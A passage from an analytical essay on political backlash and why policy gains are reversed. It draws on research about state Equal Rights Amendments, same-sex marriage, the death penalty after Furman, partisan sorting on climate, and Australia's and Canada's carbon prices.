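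He also tested whether campaigning could explain the result. In states where an amendment reached the ballot and failed, voters had heard the arguments, but their opinions did not differ significantly from those in states that never held a vote. The effect appeared only in states where the amendment passed. After passage, newspapers printed more articles about the amendments, but the ratio of negative to positive ones stayed about the same.

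If a campaign without a law changes nothing, elite-led mobilization looks like the wrong explanation. But the newspaper test is crude. It classifies articles by whether they contain words such as "good" or "bad", and it would miss sermons and direct mail, the methods Bishin and colleagues describe. States that passed an amendment may also differ in other ways from states that voted one down. And the survey question dates only from 1972, so there is little or no data from before the first states acted.

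Wheaton found similar results for same-sex marriage laws. State bans made people warmer towards gay people, and ending the bans made them cooler. He found the same pattern for abortion, marijuana and looser gun laws, but not for taxes or the minimum wage, perhaps because few people see a tax rate as part of their identity. Good Authority's *Good to Know* suggests that many public backlashes are just extreme versions of thermostatic opinion. That could explain some of Wheaton's results. It doesn't easily explain those for the Equal Rights Amendments, because the survey measured men's beliefs about women, not whether they wanted more legislation.

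### Chosen laws and imposed ones

Eugene Ofosu and colleagues found more mixed results. They used about a million responses collected over 12 years by Project Implicit, a website where visitors take tests of bias. According to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019), anti-gay bias was already stable or falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and afterwards it fell about twice as fast. But in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, bias rose just after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling.

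Eric Hehman, the senior author, suggests that support in those 15 states had not yet reached the point where most people would accept the decision. The rise seems to conflict with the claim that opinion backlash doesn't occur, but the evidence is limited. All 15 states received the ruling on the same day, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the ruling from the effect of what politicians and preachers there were saying about it. People also choose whether to visit the website, and a famous ruling may attract different visitors. A rise immediately after the ruling also doesn't show that the hostility lasted.

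Perhaps people accept a law their own state chose and resent one that a distant court imposed. Wheaton's results partly support this, since he also found that opinion turned against gay rights in states that the 2015 ruling forced to act. In Europe, where parliaments passed most of the laws recognising same-sex relationships, Aksoy and his colleagues found that attitudes improved after the laws took effect. But this explanation does not fit the Equal Rights Amendments, which voters approved in referendums.

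### How a study's design affects its answer

Some of the findings that seem to conflict can both be right, because the studies compare different things. Suppose that 40 percent of people support a cause in each of two similar states, and only one state passes a law advancing it. Ten years later, support is 50 percent in the state with the law and 60 percent in the other. The national trend would show growing support and no sign of backlash, while a comparison of the two states would show that the law left support ten points lower than it would otherwise have been.

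Something like this happened with the Equal Rights Amendments. Belief in women's equality was growing before they passed and kept growing afterwards, but from a lower level among men in the states that had one. Wheaton told the UCLA Anderson Review that the amendments set it back by "about a decade or so". Rising national support for gay rights is therefore weak evidence that court rulings did no harm. Comparing states, on the other hand, would miss the effect of a ruling that changed opinion by the same amount everywhere.

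Bishin and colleagues asked whether news of a change angers people within days, and Wheaton asked whether living under a law changes what people say over years. Quite possibly, the news does not anger people within days, but years of living under the law do change what they say.

### Furman and the return of the death penalty

In June 1972, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Furman v. Georgia* that states were imposing the death penalty arbitrarily, and it struck down their laws. By then, the country had not executed anyone for five years. Justice Potter Stewart told his clerks that the death penalty "was finished", according to The Marshall Project's *It's Been 40 Years Since the Supreme Court Tried to Fix the Death Penalty* (2016). Within four years, 35 states had passed new death penalty laws, and in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) the Court approved Georgia's.

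Public opinion moved in the same direction. The Gallup figures below appear in HotAir's *Poll* (2017), The Wilson Quarterly's *The Death Penalty's Strange Career*, Gallup's account of the *Gregg* case, and *More Indicators of the Falling Support for the Death Penalty* (2023).

| Date of poll | Americans in favour of the death penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 1966 | 42% |
| March 1972, before *Furman* | 50% |
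| November 1972, after *Furman* | 57% |
| May 1976, before *Gregg* | 66% |
| 1994 | 80% |
| October 2022 | 55% |

This fits mass opinion backlash better than anything in the research on gay rights. Support rose by seven points in eight months, opposition fell from 42 to 32 percent, and support then stayed at 60 percent or more for about four decades.

But *Furman* can't explain the whole rise. Support had already grown eight points in the six years before the ruling, while violent crime was increasing, and it kept growing for 18 years after the Court restored the penalty. Support rose faster in 1972 than before, so the ruling probably caused some of that year's increase. But Americans had also heard months of argument from politicians and others who wanted executions back before Gallup's November poll. President Richard Nixon asked the FBI for cases of convicted killers who had murdered again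 after their release. California's highest court had struck down the state's death penalty before *Furman*, and in November voters reinstated it by two to one.

Wheaton's study, which includes *Gregg*, found that restoring the death penalty reduced support for it in the affected states relative to the others, even though national support was rising toward 80 percent. The national trend alone would not reveal this effect. The result is one of his weaker ones, because the survey he used had started asking about the death penalty only just before the ruling.

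Officials needed the surge in public support less than the dates suggest. Supporters of the death penalty already outnumbered opponents before *Furman*, and most of the 35 states were replacing laws that they had enforced, or at least kept on the books, until the Court voided them. Because the justices had objected to arbitrary sentencing and not to execution itself, states could restore the penalty by writing stricter rules or, as seven did, by making death the mandatory sentence for murder. The lead opinion in *Gregg* then cited the new laws as evidence that society still accepted the penalty.

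No one can say exactly how much of the backlash was due to public opinion. Most plausibly, existing support would have been enough for many states to rewrite their laws, and the rise in support after *Furman* made this quicker and more widespread. It was the organised part of the backlash that undid the ruling. Unlike in Iowa, it did not depend on outside donors, because its leaders held office and could change the law themselves.

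### Whether to press on

If victories turn the public against a cause, a movement has reason to wait until more people support it, or to be selective about which laws it fights for. Wheaton argues for being selective. He thinks the Civil Rights Acts of the 1960s provoked a strong backlash, but one that was small compared with the benefit of giving Black Americans the vote and equal access to public places. He also thinks the state Equal Rights Amendments provoked a massive backlash and had little direct effect.

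If resistance comes from organisations that always opposed the cause, waiting achieves much less, because they will fight whenever the movement acts. Charles Anthony Smith, one of Bishin's co-authors, says in UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* that "rights should be demanded without hesitation". Opponents also have a motive to predict a public backlash whether or not they expect one. Delay can still help if the opposing organisations are in decline. The Survey Center on American Life (2026) attributes some of the progress of gay rights to weaker resistance from churches.

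Smith's advice goes further than his evidence. He and his colleagues studied a cause that was already gaining support nationally, and the Iowa justices lost their seats even though public opinion had not turned against it. A movement has to consider what its opponents could do with the support they already have, as well as whether they will gain more. Before *Furman*, half the public favoured the death penalty and legislatures could rewrite their laws, so the ruling was vulnerable even if nobody changed their mind. According to Sentience Institute's history of the campaign against the death penalty, the movement first shifted from litigation towards persuading the public in the years after that defeat.

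A movement that expects organised resistance should have its defence ready before it wins. The Iowa justices' opponents had been at work since August, but the justices refused to raise money or campaign, and the group that openly advocated keeping them started advertising less than three weeks before the election.

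## Why gains on a fringe issue are hard to keep

The Iowa justices lost their seats while support for same-sex marriage was rising, so a gain can be in danger even when public opinion is moving in its favour. Several long-standing theories in political science suggest that this should be common. Together they make an argument with five premises:

1. A window shift first brings a movement attention, and attention fades.
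2. The movement's new supporters are numerous, but few of them care enough to vote on the issue.
3. Success gives those who expect to lose a reason to organise, while supporters relax.
4. Once party leaders take sides their followers do too, and the gain then depends on who governs.
5. Because the idea was recently on the fringe, its advocates are easy to discredit.

A movement could lose a gain through any one of these five, so the argument can hold even if not all of them are true. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

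### Attention fades, but agencies remain

The economist Anthony Downs wrote *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) when Americans had suddenly become interested in pollution. He divided the rise and fall of public attention into five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. In the first stage a problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't interested. Then a dramatic event, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third stage they learn what a solution would cost, and in the fourth their interest gradually declines. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though it is still largely unsolved.

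*Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who applied the cycle to gun control. News coverage surges after a shooting, then falls unless new events keep journalists interested. Hayes adds that journalists find it hard to write a compelling story about consensus. A movement that has persuaded nearly everybody may therefore drop out of the news sooner than one that is still fighting.

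Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of it by listing the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Public works peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s and welfare in the 1960s. The environment had no changes before the 1960s, then 11 in that decade and 22 in the next. In 11 of the 12 areas that could be compared with Gallup polls, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the decade after.

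Attention does come in bursts, but the bursts have lasting effects. Peters and Hogwood point out that it matters a lot whether people discover the costs before or after the government has acted. If they discover them afterwards, an agency already has staff, a budget and clients who want to keep their benefits, and it won't disappear just because the public has lost interest. In the areas they could compare, they report that activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Downs also thought that problems which had been through the cycle almost always got more attention afterwards than they had before anyone discovered them.

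The 66 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because the first and last "decades" in the data have different lengths. The number of changes per year, calculated from the paper's own table, was higher after the peak for defence, foreign affairs and welfare, but lower for transport and housing. Reorganising an agency also doesn't necessarily strengthen it.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the same objection into a general theory, punctuated equilibrium, which holds that long routine periods alternate with dramatic change in most policy areas. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* attributes much of this pattern to friction in political institutions, which makes it hard to turn public priorities into policy. Once a burst of attention has overcome the friction and produced a new law, the same friction protects the law from its opponents, so attention can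 fade without doing the law much harm.

American environmental policy, Downs's own example, mostly supports this. *All the Leaves Are Brown*, a conservative attack on the green movement published in the Claremont Review of Books more than 30 years after Downs wrote, concedes that the movement's political and legal institutions are too well established for its ideology to go away soon. The premise is true of attention, but it doesn't show that gains are fragile. A movement is in trouble if it loses public attention before it has a law or an agency, as happens to most campaigns that have gained only a voice in the debate.

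### How 15 percent can outvote 70 percent

A politician can lose votes by backing a policy with broad support. Suppose 70 percent of voters favour a policy, and 5 percent of those supporters will base their vote on it. Another 15 percent oppose it, and 40 percent of those opponents will base their vote on it. The rest have no opinion. Opponents who base their vote on the policy then outnumber such supporters, at 6 percent of all voters compared with 3.5 percent.

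| Position | Share of all voters | Share of this group who vote on the issue | Issue voters, as a share of all voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In favour | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Opposed | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| No opinion | 15% | 0% | 0% |

If one candidate opposes the policy, another supports it, and voters who don't vote on the issue split evenly between them, the opponent wins by 51.25 percent to 48.75, even though a poll would show supporters of the policy outnumbering opponents by more than four to one. For supporters to draw level, 8.6 percent of them would have to vote on the issue instead of 5 percent. Raising that share may be a more realistic goal for a campaign than winning more supporters, because if the share stayed at 5 percent and the opposing vote didn't change, support would have to rise from 70 percent to 120 percent, which is impossible.

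The example assumes that issue voters are willing to vote for either candidate. If all the opponents would have voted for the same party anyway, they can't punish the other party. They could still matter a lot in their own party's primaries, because 6 percent of all voters is about 13 percent of a party that has 45 percent of the electorate.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to find. In the June 2026 poll on AI extinction risk, few of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, but the poll doesn't show how many opponents of AI regulation vote on that issue. The imbalance doesn't always favour opponents. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that in March 2026, 44 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change and 23 percent did not worry at all. Worrying is not the same as voting, but opinion like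 that is hard to describe as broad and indifferent.

A stronger objection is that people can hold a view for decades without giving it much priority. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of polls that repeated the same questions. Pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had lasted.

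This premise assumes that support which rarely decides people's votes is also short-lived. When supporters rarely vote based on an issue, its gains are vulnerable to a determined minority, and the arithmetic shows how small that minority can be. But their support may still last, and a movement that keeps its 70 percent support can try again after a defeat.

### Losers organise and winners relax

Opponents often care more because they each have more at stake. The economist Mancur Olson explained the consequences in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a regulation costs each of 100 companies $10 million a year and is worth $20 a year to each of 100 million people. The public gains $2 billion a year and the companies lose $1 billion. A company that could save $10 million has good reason to help pay for lobbyists, but hardly anybody will write to a legislator over $20, and each person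 can hope somebody else will.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this by sorting policies into four kinds, depending on whether the benefits and the costs each fall on a small group or on nearly everybody.

| | A small group benefits | Nearly everybody benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A small group pays** | Two organised sides fight, as business and unions do over workplace safety | Opponents are better organised, as with limits on industrial pollution |
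| **Nearly everybody pays** | Beneficiaries are better organised, as with farm subsidies | Neither side has much reason to organise, as with Social Security |

Wilson thought that pollution limits and similar policies could pass when a skilled advocate, much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, used a scandal or a crisis to rouse the public. The difficulty comes later, when the public has lost interest but the companies still have to comply with the rule.

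Before a window shift, the companies in this example have no reason to spend money, because nobody is about to regulate them. Opponents of Medicare for All started to fight it in earnest only once it looked possible. Supporters may instead relax at that point. Wheaton's model of the Equal Rights Amendments includes this assumption, and Gallup's climate polls offer slight evidence for it. Between 2009 and 2016, when Barack Obama was president for nearly all of the period, an average of 49 percent of Democrats worried a great deal about climate change. The average since 2017 has been 69 percent, but that period includes Joe Biden's term as well as Donald Trump's two, so feeling safe under a friendly president can't be the whole explanation.

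The same figures support the main objection to the premise, that a threat also rouses the people who would lose from a reversal. Gallup suggests that the second Trump administration's efforts to undo climate policy may explain why concern has stayed near its record. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought the news underestimated the seriousness of global warming rose from 38 to 44 percent. Abortion is a more dramatic case, because the end of *Roe v. Wade* hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Once a policy has run for some years, its beneficiaries stand to lose something they already have, and Olson's reasoning then works in their favour.

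But supporters tend to mobilise late, as they did over abortion, and restoring a repealed law requires a new majority. The premise is sound for policies in Wilson's upper right-hand box, but much less convincing for a gain that gives a small group something valuable, since that group will probably organise to keep it.

### US climate opinion and party cues

The best evidence in this argument concerns party leaders. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about which side to take. When enough people follow these cues, opinions on an issue line up with party, which political scientists call partisan sorting. American views on climate change are the standard example because they started out barely partisan.

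According to Gallup, support for spending more on environmental protection was typically only about ten points higher among Democrats than among Republicans from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party became an increasingly important determinant of environmental concern. In 2000, the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about climate change was only 14 points higher than the share of Republicans. By 2017, 66 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans worried that much, a gap of 48 points. On air pollution, the gap in the Gallup poll was 35 points.

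The table adds later figures from Gallup and, in the last row, from Pew Research Center (2026). Pew counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.

| View of climate change | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human pollution is the main cause, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Human pollution is the main cause, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Worry a great deal, average for 2009–2016 | 49% | 15% | 34 |
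| Worry a great deal, average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 |
| Federal government does too little, 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 |

In March 2026, only 6 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. But the gap in worry between the parties grew mostly because Democrats became more worried, which accounts for 20 of the 24 points it grew between the two periods. On the cause of warming, both parties moved a long way in opposite directions.

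National totals hide most of this. Egan and Mullin (2017), in *Climate Change*, reviewed the polling and found no meaningful long-term change in mass opinion, because the parties moved in opposite directions and largely cancelled each other out. Gallup's latest national figures are higher than those of the early 2010s, but they still don't show the parties' opposing movements, which are the largest change of the past 25 years.

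The usual explanation for Republican doubts about climate change is a campaign by fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Democratic politicians did more to cause these doubts. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track which politicians appeared in news stories about climate change and what they said. Republican scepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. In an experiment they ran with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more sceptical views than Republicans who did not.

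The pair's summary of their research, the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, explains why they think Republican leaders mattered less. At times, Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of news stories about climate change, and at least 90 percent of their messages supported climate science or climate action. Republican politicians appeared in fewer and fewer stories, and while George W. Bush was president, under 20 percent of their messages cast doubt on the science. Republican voters therefore heard a clear message from people they distrusted and a vague one from their own side. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, appeared in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change in 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out. About 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him.

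The experiment shows that an opposing party's cue can push people away, at least for the length of a survey, but it is less clear that this explains the history. Democratic cues became more common just as the subject became more prominent, so the polls can't easily separate the effects of the two. Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale's programme on climate communication, told Axios (2018) that Republican belief in climate change peaked in 2008, during John McCain's presidential campaign, and dropped 14 percent by 2010. If Gore had driven Republicans away, belief should have been falling by 2008. Leiserowitz calls McCain a "climate champion", which suggests that Republicans were following their own nominee and stopped when he lost. Rush Limbaugh's attacks on the science on conservative talk radio, which began in the 1990s, are also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on Democratic messages.

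Either way, voters were responding to politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, supports this by comparing two subjects on which scientists agree. How much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether they doubted climate change, but it did not predict whether they doubted evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, the amount of news they took in should have made little difference on either subject.

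Another weakness of comparing polls from different years is that a party's members change. A Republican who worried about the climate in 2001 might call herself an independent today, and the gap between the parties would grow without anyone changing their mind about the science. An experiment avoids this problem by giving different cues to similar people at the same time. Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements about the same policies, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some people about a liberal position he had taken and others about a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him in either direction. So were people who described themselves as conservatives, although a principled conservative should have resisted the liberal cue.

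Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideological principle does. All the cues in their experiment came from Trump, an unusually dominant leader, so it is weaker evidence about Democrats. But it gives no reason to think Democrats are different, and the growth in their concern about the climate is what we would expect if they follow their leaders too.

A movement that wins over a party leader can therefore gain millions of supporters who have never considered the arguments. It can lose them just as fast when the leader changes position or loses office. It also gains opponents among people who dislike that leader. Merkley and Stecula describe a trade-off between making an issue prominent and keeping it out of party politics. Hayes's remark about consensus makes this trade-off look even worse, because a movement that stays out of party politics may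 get little coverage.

The best objection is that a party's support also protects a cause. A party that has adopted a cause will defend it in the legislature even when the public has stopped paying attention, and a cause that no party adopts may never become law. Party positions in Washington also may not extend to the rest of the country. Surveys that Merkley and Stecula cite found broad agreement between Republican and Democratic state and local officials on the existence of global warming and the policies needed.

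The sorting is among the best-established findings in public opinion research. How much the gain then depends on who governs varies with its form. A US president can cancel a predecessor's orders within weeks, and a new Australian government repealed the country's carbon price, but repealing a US statute usually requires control of both houses of Congress and the presidency.

### The stigma of having been fringe

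People tend to dislike activists, even those whose goals they share. Nadia Bashir and her colleagues (2013) found that participants saw feminists and environmentalists as eccentric and militant. This stereotype made them less willing to associate with "typical" activists, and therefore less willing to adopt the behaviour those activists recommended. Opponents of a new idea can exploit the stereotype by talking about who believes the idea instead of whether it is true.

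Bashir's studies show that the stereotype can reduce an activist's influence, but they don't show that the stereotype comes from an issue's fringe origins. By 2013, environmentalism and feminism had been part of ordinary politics for decades, so either the stigma lasts a very long time or, more likely, people dislike activists for being activists. Gore had been vice president, so his difficulty with Republicans had even less to do with fringe origins.

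Respected converts can also remove some of the stigma. Merkley and Stecula give the example of Mark Lynas, a campaigner against genetically modified crops who later began to defend them. In a 2019 experiment, people who saw his old argument followed by his new one became more favourable to the crops than people who saw only a scientific argument. Merkley and Stecula also cite research finding that statements by Republican politicians who accept climate science reduced denial among Republican voters.

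Lynas is an imperfect model for a fringe movement because he moved towards the scientific mainstream. A fringe movement needs an insider to leave the mainstream, and that insider may lose the reputation that made the conversion valuable. McCain's example also suggests that a respected messenger helps only while people are listening to him. Still, this premise is the weakest of the five. The stereotype is real and probably makes gains harder to win, but there is little evidence that it causes movements to lose them.

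### Are fringe gains any more fragile than others?

Most of this argument applies equally to mainstream issues. Peters and Hogwood found bursts of activity in agriculture and public works as well as in newer areas. Olson's reasoning also applies to tariffs, and a determined minority can outvote an indifferent majority on any subject. Only the claim about stigma is specific to fringe ideas, and it has the least support.

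Patashnik's work suggests that ordinary gains may have become more fragile too. In an essay summarised in Brown University's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, he argues that older research on how policies build their own support came from a period when the parties were less polarised and competed less intensely. New programmes could become established because fewer people were trying to remove them. Now that backlash reaches almost every area of policy, a movement that expects its law to become as secure as Social Security did may be relying on conditions that no longer exist.

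Fringe issues are at a disadvantage because they are usually new to most voters. Merkley and Stecula argue that people follow their leaders most closely on novel and complicated subjects, and that politicians have much less power to move opinion on an old one such as abortion. Tesler's contrast between climate change and evolution supports the same conclusion. When a fringe idea enters mainstream politics, most people have no settled opinion about it, no experience of the policy and no organisation that speaks for them on it. Party leaders can then divide the public along party lines within a few years. Voters already know roughly what they think about a new policy on an old subject, such as a change in tax rates.

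This disadvantage comes from novelty, so an obscure technical proposal that nobody ever ridiculed would share it, and it should shrink as the issue gets older. To find out whether fringe origins matter beyond novelty, researchers would have to compare the survival rates of laws that passed at about the same time and imposed similar burdens, some based on ideas that had been unthinkable ten years earlier and some not. Without that comparison, the reversal of many famous fringe victories is weak evidence that fringe origins matter, because ordinary laws that disappear rarely become famous.

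## Gains that were reversed: the Equal Rights Amendment and carbon prices

A close look at a few famous reversals can show which step failed, though not whether fringe gains are more fragile than ordinary ones. The Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, passed Congress easily in 1972 but fell three states short of ratification. Australia charged companies for their carbon emissions for two years, then repealed the law. Canada began charging consumers for the carbon in their fuel in 2019 and ended the charge in 2025, even though the government returned most of the money to them.

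### From Congress to the states

The suffragist Alice Paul began campaigning for an equal rights amendment in 1923, three years after American women won the vote. Many women's groups feared that it would void laws protecting women at work, according to EBSCO's *Equal Rights Amendment Fails State Ratification*, and labour unions also opposed it. The amendment made little progress in Congress until 1970, when Representative Martha Griffiths forced a House vote with a discharge petition, a rarely successful way of taking a bill from a committee that refuses to act. By then public opinion had become more favourable and the United Auto Workers had endorsed the amendment. The House approved it by 354 to 24 in October 1971 and the Senate by 84 to 8 the following March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Equal Rights Amendment*.

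Three-quarters of the states, or 38 of the 50, then had to ratify the amendment within seven years. Hawaii ratified it on the day of the Senate vote.

| Period | New ratifications | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | 22 | 22 |
| 1973 | 8 | 30 |
| 1974 | 3 | 33 |
| 1975 | 1 | 34 |
| 1976 | 0 | 34 |
| 1977 | 1 | 35 |
| 1978 to June 1982 | 0 | 35 |

By 1979, five legislatures had also voted to rescind their ratifications. Supporters persuaded Congress to move the deadline from March 1979 to June 1982, but the House approved the extension by only 233 to 189. That 55 percent majority was well short of the two-thirds needed to propose an amendment, though some members who voted against the extension may have favoured the ERA but thought it unfair to change the rules halfway. In 1981, a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the extension was invalid and that states could rescind. The Supreme Court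 vacated his ruling as moot after the new deadline passed, leaving both questions unresolved.

Most Americans continued to support the amendment. Approval never fell below 54 percent, and in August 1981 Gallup found 63 percent in favour, more than in any earlier survey. But the missing ratifications had to come from the states where support was weakest. Opponents can block an amendment by holding just 13 states, and in nearly all of them they need a majority in only one chamber of the legislature. Illinois required a 60 percent vote to ratify. Remapping Debate's *ERA* reports that seven women there went on hunger strike for 37 days, stopping when the amendment failed by four votes, and that it also fell a handful of votes short in Florida.

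### Schlafly's campaign

Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative author from Illinois, founded STOP ERA in 1972. "STOP" stood for "Stop Taking Our Privileges", meaning the privileges of wives and mothers. Her volunteers, many of them homemakers and churchgoers, concentrated on state legislators and brought them home-baked bread. The amendment's supporters did not set up an umbrella organisation, ERAmerica, until 1976, when 34 states had ratified and progress had almost stopped.

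Schlafly was probably right that the ERA would have exposed women to the military draft. Senator Sam Ervin had proposed exempting women from compulsory service and from combat, and the Senate had rejected the idea, so opponents could truthfully say that Congress had considered an exemption and refused it. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the existing Constitution allowed the government to register only men for the draft, but the ERA might well have changed that result.

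She also argued that the amendment would end a husband's legal duty to support his wife. Supporters replied that courts hardly ever enforced this duty within a marriage, and that states could apply it to both spouses. But a woman who had given up paid work decades earlier, expecting her husband to provide for her, had reason to worry about a change in the rules, even if it might help her daughters. Other opponents objected to giving Congress the power to enforce the amendment in areas, such as family law, that had been left to the states. Some also predicted that the amendment would lead to shared public toilets, which was much less plausible.

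SoRelle's account of backlash as resistance to a loss of status fits part of the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment. Many homemakers thought the women's movement looked down on them, but they also thought they might lose money and legal protection.

### Support for a principle

Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist who had worked for ratification, tried to explain in *Why We Lost the ERA* (1986) how an amendment with steady majority support could lose. Most people with traditional views about the roles of men and women told pollsters that they favoured the ERA, but approval fell among people who expected it to change those roles. History News Network quotes her conclusion that much of the backing was "a support for abstract rights, not for real changes". Opponents could therefore defeat the amendment by getting legislators to talk about its consequences, without turning anyone against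 equality.

Mansbridge also thought that both sides had reason to exaggerate those consequences, because few people will volunteer their time for a small legal change. Supporters talked about women's lower pay, though the ERA would have bound governments and not private employers. Opponents talked about the collapse of the family. The amendment's immediate effects would probably have been modest, because the Supreme Court had started to strike down laws that discriminated by sex while ratification was pending. The exaggeration presumably hurt supporters more, since a legislator who distrusted both sides' predictions could leave the Constitution as it was.

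In a later article, Mansbridge, who had supported the amendment, blamed its defeat more on her own side's failure to listen than on Schlafly. This is hard to test. If supporters had accepted Ervin's proposal to exempt women from the draft, they might have won three more states, but many of them thought the exemption would concede the principle of the whole amendment.

The Republican Party, which had first endorsed an equal rights amendment in 1940, dropped its endorsement from its 1980 platform. No state had ratified the amendment since 1977, so the platform change did not cause ratification to stall. The party seems to have been following activists who had already organised, though its decision made the last few states harder to win. By contrast, party leaders seem to have changed the views of much of the American public on climate.

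Supporters lost the amendment but won much of what they had wanted through the courts. The legal scholar Reva Siegel and others call the resulting body of law the "de facto ERA". It is less secure than an amendment, because a later Supreme Court can narrow it without the states' approval.

### The amendment's present status

Nevada ratified in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and Virginia in 2020, which brings the count to 38 if one ignores both the deadline and the rescissions. Supporters argue that the deadline doesn't bind the states because Congress put it in the preamble to its resolution, not in the amendment's text. They also point to the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which the states finished ratifying in 1992, 203 years after Congress proposed it, though that amendment never had a deadline. Opponents argue that states debated the ERA on the understanding that the deadline was binding. The Alabama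 Attorney General's Office (2024) wrote to President Joe Biden that every judge to consider the question had agreed the amendment expired decades ago.

Colleen Shogan, the Archivist, who publishes amendments, sided with the ERA's opponents. In the National Archives' *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process* (2024), she said she could not certify the ERA, citing court decisions and two Justice Department opinions. Biden declared it part of the Constitution anyway in January 2025, days before leaving office, but presidents have no formal role in amending it, and the Archivist did not publish the amendment. The ERA was still not formally part of the Constitution in June 2026, according to CBS News' *The Equal Rights Amendment*.

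### Australia's two-year carbon price

Julia Gillard's Labor government passed Australia's carbon price into law in 2011 and started charging large emitters in July 2012. The price started at A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to World Book's *Australia Repeals Carbon Emissions Measure* (2014), and was A$24.15 by the time of repeal, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Australia repeals carbon tax legislation* (2014). Companies were to pay a fixed price for three years and then trade permits at a market price. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 16 2013–14* explains that the fixed period made the scheme look like a tax. This mattered because Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government.

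Tony Abbott, who led the conservative opposition, made repeal of the carbon price a central promise of his 2013 election campaign. His side warned that a lamb roast would cost A$100 and that the steel town of Whyalla would disappear. His more serious arguments were that the carbon price raised costs for households and businesses, that other countries were doing less, and that emissions had not fallen.

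Abbott was right about costs. Research by the economist Frank Jotzo estimates that the carbon price raised household power prices by about 10 percent. The claim about emissions was wrong, at least for electricity, where emissions fell by 8.2 percent compared with the two years before. Mining Monthly's *Despite its demise, the carbon price has cut emissions* puts the fall at 29 million tonnes and reports the researchers' estimate that the price caused 11 to 17 million tonnes of it, or roughly two-fifths to three-fifths.

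The government had compensated households for the carbon price, largely through income tax cuts and higher benefits. This is a weak way to build support for the price, because people can keep the compensation after the price has gone. Abbott promised that they would. His repeal package cancelled tax cuts that had not yet started, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 3 2014–15*, but left the existing ones in place.

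Abbott's coalition won the election but lacked a Senate majority, so it needed the votes of a new party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer to repeal the carbon price. Palmer's party withdrew its support at the last minute, then restored it after days of talks. The Senate passed the repeal by 39 votes to 32 on 17 July 2014 (Parry, 2014, *Australia abolishes divisive carbon tax*).

Abbott had promised households savings of A$550 a year. Five years after the repeal, wholesale electricity prices had almost doubled and emissions were higher than before the carbon price, according to RenewEconomy's *Five years after carbon price repeal, Australia remains in policy abyss*. The outlet supports climate action. Electricity prices also rose for several reasons, so these figures don't show what would have happened without repeal. Carbon pricing partly returned in 2023, when a Labor government tightened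 rules it had inherited from the conservatives. These rules make the largest industrial sites keep their emissions below a falling limit or buy credits, and households receive no bill.

### Canada's charge and its rebates

Canada's government tried harder than Australia's to connect the price with the compensation. From 2019 it imposed a charge on petrol, natural gas and other fuels in provinces without an adequate system of their own, and paid most of the proceeds back to households. The price started at C$20 per tonne in 2019 and was scheduled to rise by C$10 a year to C$50 in 2022, then by C$15 a year to C$170 in 2030, according to the Government of Canada's *The federal carbon pollution pricing benchmark*. The charge reached C$80 in 2024, which added about 18 cents to a litre of petrol.

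Rebates depended on family size and province but not on fuel use, so people still saved money by driving less. In the last quarterly payment, a family of four received C$302 in Ontario and C$456 in Alberta, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025). The government said eight in ten households got back more than they paid. Opponents replied that this figure left out the charge's indirect effects on the economy.

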